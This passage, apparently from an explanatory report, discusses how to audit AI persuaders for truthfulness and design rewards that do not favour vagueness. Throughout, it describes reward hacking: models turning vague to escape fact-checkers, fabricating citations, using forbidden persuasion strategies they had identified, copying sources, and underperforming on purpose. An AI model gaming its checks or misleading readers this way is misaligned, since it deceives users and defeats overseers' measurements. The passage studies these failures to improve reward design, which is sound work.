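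An auditor of persuasive messages usually has no such record and must create one. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests whether news previews mislead by omission. It uses the full article as the record and keeps only stories where readers need to know something such as why an event happened. The auditor can similarly choose test issues where one missing fact would change a reader's conclusion, and write that fact down before seeing any messages. For Northgate, that fact would be that the trial ended because its grant ran out.

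### What readers believe afterwards

The most direct measure of truthfulness is whether readers hold more accurate beliefs after reading a message. This measure covers false claims, vague claims, omissions and paltering (misleading people with true statements) together, without requiring anyone to decide what a sentence means.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links affected people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Vaccine-skeptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. One *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination reached more than 50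 million Facebook users. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, reports that this was over six times the views of all the flagged content combined.

The gap arose almost entirely because people saw unflagged posts more often, since a flagged post did more harm per view. The figure of 46 therefore doesn't apply to a persuader, whose true and false claims reach the same listener. But the study shows that a fact-checker can miss most of the harm, and that measuring the effect on readers can reveal it.

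*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of deception in conversations with language models, called *belief misalignment*. In one of the paper's four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features, such as its size or whether it has a garage. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature. Belief misalignment is the distance between those beliefs and the truth. It matched human judgements of deception better than the alternatives tested, including counting false statements. One alternative measured only how much the buyer's beliefs had changed, so it counted a buyer who had learned the truth as deceived.

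The buyer was also a language model, with no reason to suspect the seller. In the formal version of the measure, the seller either states a feature, truly or falsely, or leaves it out, so that version doesn't cover vague remarks such as "plenty of room". People may react differently to vagueness than a trusting simulated buyer does.

An auditor should therefore test some real readers rather than simply ask them whether a persuader misled them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with one correct answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered again. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been right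 persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, which readers of political arguments seldom get, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%.

The same design works for an audit. A question such as whether Northgate should give schoolchildren free bus passes has no correct answer, but questions about the relevant facts do, so the auditor asks readers those before and after they read a message. Some should cover facts that the message only hints at, such as why the trial ended. The auditor randomly assigns readers to a message from one of the three models or to an unrelated text, then compares how far each group's final answers are from the truth.

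Suppose readers' guesses about the trial's effect on attendance are initially off by an average of six points from the true figure of 3%. The average error rises to 20 points among readers of the persuasion-only model's message, with its invented figure of 30%, and to 15 points among readers of the joint model's message, with its "large gains". The factuality reward has reduced the harm, but despite the joint model's 90% accuracy, its readers' guesses are still less accurate than before they read the message. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the auditor needs about 63 readers per model to detect this five-point difference and about 175 to detect a three-point difference.

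Tests on readers are too slow to run at every checkpoint, and they don't show which sentences misled them. The auditor can sort statements throughout training, check natural readings at a few checkpoints and test readers on the final models. The reader tests will also mislead some participants, so the auditor has to correct their false impressions afterwards. Costello and colleagues did this with a second conversation, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims. In the experiment where GPT-4o could invent evidence, belief in the conspiracy theories was 3.2 points lower after the second conversation than before the first.

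## Choosing a reward that does not favour vagueness

A developer whose audit finds drift towards vagueness has to change the reward. The simplest option is to change how the reward scores claims that the checker can't settle. If that isn't enough, the developer can reward true claims, require sources, restrict the evidence the persuader can use, score the persuader's confidence, or add a judge that assesses the whole message.

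### Counting inconclusive claims as unsupported

Under this rule, a claim earns credit only if the checker finds evidence for it. This can work well when the checker is perfect. In some of their logic-puzzle runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the model only for answers that came with a valid proof, and it stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. But every correct answer in those puzzles has a short proof, unlike many true statements about Northgate.

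A reward that penalises uncheckable claims can also penalise true but obscure facts. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked up 40,840 citations from language models in several databases. The lookup could neither confirm nor refute 35% of them, and its verdicts agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. Academic indexes don't cover American court cases, so Naboulsi recorded cases missing from the legal database as unverifiable rather than fabricated, to avoid mislabelling genuine rulings.

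A persuader trained under this rule would learn to choose facts that many web pages repeat. It might drop the Northgate trial in favour of national statistics that are less relevant to the town. It would also lose reward for saying that nobody knows how many parents keep children at home, if the checker treated that as a claim and found nothing about it. And it could still use statements too vague for the extraction step to pick up.

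Giving inconclusive claims half credit is gentler. A claim that the checker can't settle then earns as much on average as a specific claim with an even chance of passing, so the persuader gains by making any claim with a lower chance vague. The developer could give half credit only to claims that lack evidence and none to claims that lack detail, but an invented survey would still earn half credit because it lacks only evidence.

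Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, penalised vagueness directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims, each with a confidence score, before writing an answer. A language model graded the list on relevance, faithfulness to Llama's reasoning, and whether each claim was objective, self-contained and independently verifiable. If any grade fell below a threshold, the whole response scored −1. The trained model's claims in biographies were 65.9% accurate, compared with 47.1% for Chen and colleagues' method. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers scored their own model on the claims it had listed but used VeriScore to extract the other model's claims.

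The weakness of this reward for training a persuader is that it scores the list and not the message. Liu and Wang's system writes the final answer from the list in a separate step, where a persuader could add generalities. Applying the rule to the message itself would forbid "Every child deserves that chance" as well as "Studies show large gains".

### Paying for true claims

A developer can also set a minimum number of supported claims, K. The message then gets two scores, its accuracy S/T and its recall, which is S/K up to a maximum of 1. Their harmonic mean, which researchers call F1@K, is

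2S/(T + K)

as long as S is no higher than K.

With K set at ten, the ten-claim Northgate message scores 12/20, or 0.60. Replacing a false claim with a true one raises the score to 0.70, while replacing it with a vague statement that escapes the checker raises it only to 0.63. The gap between the two replacements is about twice as large as under accuracy alone. A gap remains when only one false claim is left, where a true replacement scores 1.00 and a vague one 0.95.

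The minimum also changes when an unsure persuader should make a specific claim. Adding one now raises the reward if its chance of passing is above S/(T + K − 1), where S is the number of true claims among the others. In this message the threshold is 32%, compared with 67% under accuracy alone. The persuader has less reason to be vague but more reason to guess, because even a statistic that is twice as likely to be false as true raises its reward.

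K is hard to choose. Once a message has K supported claims, recall stops rising and the incentive to be vague returns. Amatya and colleagues set K at the median number of claims in a pool of models' answers, and found that changing the pool changed the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1.

**A fixed penalty per claim.** Liu and Wang avoided setting a minimum number of claims by giving 1 point for each supported claim and subtracting 0.6 for every claim, supported or not. The reward is S − 0.6T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being supported, and this threshold doesn't rise as the message becomes more accurate. Correcting a false claim always earns 0.4 more than deleting it or making it too vague to extract. A penalty of 1.0 made the model too cautious and reduced its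 recall.

Neither formula distinguishes a useful true claim from filler. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that a relevance term can restrain filler, but only if the reward for detail stays small. When they kept the relevance term and raised the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1, supported claims rose from 32.8 to 44.2 per answer and unsupported claims rose from 12.8 to 17.0. The share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer fell from 51.8% to 45.7%.

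### Requiring a source for every statistic

A source gives the checker somewhere to look, which helps with obscure facts. If the persuader cites the council's minutes, the checker can confirm the Northgate trial even though a web search would miss it. But requiring sources can also lead the persuader to give false ones.

Naboulsi asked 12 open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, with different instructions. Nine of the models had received the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt asked those nine for at least two citations, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, by 28 points. In the three models without the later training, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, partly because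 they seldom cited anything.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources existed. The model scored the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. A reward that counts sources would have the same flaw. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the experiment can't show that rewards caused the fabrication.

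Checking that a source exists catches invented citations, but not real ones that fail to support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents, which can search for papers. Only 0.7% were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The 15.9% may be too high, because the judge read only titles and abstracts and could have missed support elsewhere in the paper. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that reading only the start of a cited passage inflates the measured rate of unsupported citations severalfold. It also warns against testing a checker on easy cases, because a threshold that caught 90% of obviously mismatched citations caught only 37% of the harder errors that people had labelled.

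Developers have already used rewards that open the source. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent partly on whether its citations supported its claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapted this reward and describes the steps:

1. The program splits the report into cited and uncited claims.
2. For a cited claim, a judge reads the cited text and grades how well it supports the claim and whether it contains relevant information.
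3. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation.
4. The reward averages the scores of all the claims.

Judging whether uncited claims need a source matters most for keeping the reward from favouring vagueness. A rule that covers only statistics would miss "Studies show large gains in attendance", but a judge would probably decide that it needs a source.

The persuader can still game this reward. Shao and colleagues mention copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citation match perfectly. A persuader could also cite the one study that favours its case, or cite the Northgate trial for "large gains", which would work if the judge overlooked the word "large". The benefit is also uncertain, since Shao and colleagues got similar overall results with and without the citation reward.

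A reward for belief change may not discourage bad citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), a site where people compare answers from AI search tools, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with users' preferences as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Users of scientific tools seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025) found that they preferred correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer citations and marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Someone chatting about bus fares is probably more like a user of a general search tool than of a scientific one. However, these studies measured which answers people liked, which may differ from what changes their minds.

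### The ten-claim message under each rule

The table shows the score if the persuader changes one of the four false claims in the Northgate message and the other nine claims keep their verdicts. The extraction step skips the "loose" statement, while the "vague" one is extracted but gets an inconclusive verdict. Both source rules count inconclusive claims as unsupported.

| Reward | False figure kept, with a real but irrelevant source | Loose statement | Vague statement | True filler | Correct figure |
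|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, inconclusive claims dropped | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, inconclusive claims counted as unsupported | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum of ten supported claims | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Any real source counts as support | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Checker opens the source | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

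In the fact-checking part of the reward, no replacement scores higher than the correct figure, but filler always scores as high, so the belief-change part decides between them. If the correct figure is a disappointing 3%, filler about the benefits of education may persuade better. If any real source counts as support, the persuader does best by keeping its incorrect figure of 30% and citing one.

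Counting inconclusive claims as unsupported moves the persuader from vague statements to loose ones. With a weight of 20 on the factuality score, the minimum raises the persuasion advantage that a loose statement needs over the correct figure from 0.67 points to 1.4. A sensible combination would therefore count inconclusive claims as unsupported, set a minimum or a fixed penalty per claim, check the sources and add a relevance term to discourage filler.

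### Limiting the persuader to supplied evidence

The developer can give the persuader a list of facts and allow it to use no others. An auditor can then recognise an invented statistic by checking the list instead of the whole web.

A list doesn't stop fabrication by itself, as the Old Bailey prosecutors showed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* also tested a prompt that defined the allowed and forbidden strategies. Before training, the prompt reduced forbidden strategies by 6% and 14% in the two models, but the effect faded as training went on. The models identified the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and used them anyway. The developer therefore has to enforce the list through the reward.

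Without that training pressure, models can stay close to the facts they receive. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system that writes persuasive property listings from attributes such as price and floor area. Its listings were mostly faithful, and more faithful than those written by human estate agents.

The main drawback is a narrower range of use. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) draws its arguments from a curated collection of debate evidence that ends in 2022, so its developers told the system to act as if it were still 2022. They warn that it may do worse on topics with little evidence and may not select the strongest or most current evidence. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a looser design, which lets the model draft freely and then fact-checks each part. If a part fails,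 the system works out what question that part was meant to answer, retrieves facts and uses them to make the same kind of appeal.

A persuader can stick to the list and still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, how to order them and how vaguely to describe them. Whoever compiles the list can also bias it. If the council leaves out the expired grant, checking claims against the list will not reveal the omission.

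### Scoring confidence

All the rewards described so far treat a hedged claim as either supported or not. A developer who wants honest hedges can ask the persuader to state its confidence as a number and score it like a dated forecast, by its squared difference from the outcome (the Brier score).

Suppose the persuader writes that free passes "probably" raise attendance by at least 2%, and claims like this one are true 60% of the time. If it states a confidence of 0.6, its average score is

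0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If it claims to be 95% sure, the average rises to 0.36, and if it plays safe with 30%, to 0.33. Lower scores are better, so honesty wins. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the stated confidence is *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. A flat penalty for false claims has no such property, because it takes no account of how confidently the persuader made them.

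*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used this idea in a training method called RLCR. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. The training made the models' stated confidence more accurate without reducing performance. On subjects outside the training data, though, calibration error was often still high, and a model could be very sure of several contradictory answers.

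One problem with using this reward for a persuader is that it doesn't discourage unlikely claims. If the persuader states its confidence *p* honestly, the expected reward for a claim is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is never negative. The persuader therefore loses nothing on average by adding a wild claim and labelling it 5% likely, even though a listener may remember the claim and forget the label. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each claim fixes this.

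The other gap is that the reward favours vague claims. The specific claim about attendance earns 0.36 on average, while "Free passes can affect attendance" earns 0.98 at 99% confidence because it is almost certainly true. Calibration rewards the persuader for knowing how sure it is, not for being informative. The developer should therefore choose which claims to score, for example by asking the persuader how likely it is that attendance rose by at least 2%, 10% and 20%, and compare the answers with what readers take from the message.

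Long messages are harder to train on than short answers. Liu and Wang added a Brier term for each claim to their factuality reward, and about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As more claims became correct, high confidence usually scored well. The training algorithm also compared whole answers containing different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were true rather than how well the model's confidence matched their accuracy.

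Their solution was to train confidence separately, on pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence. Afterwards, the factuality reward updated only the wording of the claims. In their tests, a randomly chosen true claim had higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one 67% of the time, which is better than the 62% for the best joint reward and 50% for guessing, but still modest.

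The Brier score alone would not have shown this. If 80% of a persuader's claims are true and it always states a confidence of 0.8, its Brier score is a respectable 0.16, even though its confidence is no higher for true claims than for false ones. An auditor should also report the ranking test.

### Judging the whole message

A language model that judges the whole message can penalise the misleading order, emphasis and omissions that claim-by-claim rewards miss. Its value depends on its reliability, and both people and models have agreed poorly on broad questions about misleading text.

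Giving the judge more information than the persuader had may help. In *DR Tulu*, a language model wrote the grading criteria after reading several answers to the same question and the pages retrieved for each, so it could detect tricks that recurred across answers, such as the copied text. Updating the criteria throughout training added up to 2 points to average scores on outside tests. A small open model as judge did only 1.3 points worse than GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. For Northgate, the judge should be told that the grant expired, so that it can penalise a message that blames the car park.

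Training will still reinforce whatever the judge rewards by mistake. A persuader might add a token caveat or adopt an even-handed tone while leaving the same false impression. Shao and colleagues found that higher reward during training did not always mean higher scores on outside tests. A developer should therefore keep a second judge, and preferably some human readers, out of training and use them only for the audit.

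### Should a reward penalise hedges?

Developers who want commitment argue that nobody can check a claim that the persuader hasn't clearly made. "Passes may help some children" survives almost any evidence, and a reward that leaves it alone gives the persuader somewhere to hide. Experiments with "I don't know" answers support the concern:

- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the payment for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. One small model went from almost never abstaining at −0.5 to always abstaining at +0.3.
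- *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. When all the sampled answers to a question are wrong or abstentions, abstaining always beats the average and spreads. Once every sample abstains, learning stops, as it did in the runs that collapsed into bluffing.
- *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses the same collapse mathematically and proposes a repair close to RLCR, with more weight on correctness than on calibration.

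The opposing concern is false confidence. Naboulsi summarises a statistical argument that ordinary training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the same criticism of rewards that score only right and wrong. *KARL* found that such rewards eliminated abstention and led to high rates of false answers. In the medical experiment, another model responded better to the +0.3 reward, abstaining on 41% of questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. A less specific claim can also be the honest one. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites work in which making doubtful claims less specific gave better long answers than removing them.

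For persuaders, false confidence seems the more serious concern. A reward for belief change already discourages open hedging and would also discourage constant abstention. An extra penalty on hedge words would mainly remove honest doubt and leave confident generalities such as "Studies show large gains" untouched. The developer should instead penalise wording that does not match the evidence.

*TIAR* (2026) suggests one way to do this. If a model gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, however hard the question is. *TIAR* instead sets the reward for abstaining at 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's own attempts that succeed, so abstaining gets 1 if the model always fails and −1 if it always succeeds. A similar rule for hedges would penalise the persuader for writing that fares "may"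 have risen when it can easily establish whether they have, and reward it for admitting that nobody has surveyed the parents. The developer would have to estimate *p* outside the persuasive conversation, or the persuader could increase its reward by failing on purpose.

### What an audit report should state

Whichever reward the developer chooses, a reader of the audit needs four figures to tell truthfulness from vagueness: claim-level accuracy, the checkable share, the number of true claims per message, and accuracy under both treatments of inconclusive verdicts. The table gives these figures for two of the invented models, whose messages have 20 statements each. In this example, the checker extracts one of the persuasion-only model's four uncheckable statements and four of the joint model's ten, and rates all the extracted uncheckable statements inconclusive.

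| Figure | Persuasion only | Persuasion plus factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, inconclusive claims dropped | 69% | 90% |
| Accuracy, inconclusive claims counted as unsupported | 65% | 64% |
| Checkable share | 80% | 50% |
| True claims per message | 11 | 9 |

The 21-point gain disappears when inconclusive claims count as unsupported, and the joint model tells its readers fewer true things.

The report should also state how messages without claims were scored. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, FAITH, the method that reduced answers to one word, had an accuracy of 10% on general instructions when such answers counted as zero and 78% when the researchers excluded them. They recommend reporting claim counts, abstention rates and scores that ignore irrelevant claims.

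Comparing two audits also requires knowing each one's extraction tool and version, the evidence its checker could search, the length of its messages and its mix of topics. The auditor should run the scoring more than once, because two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
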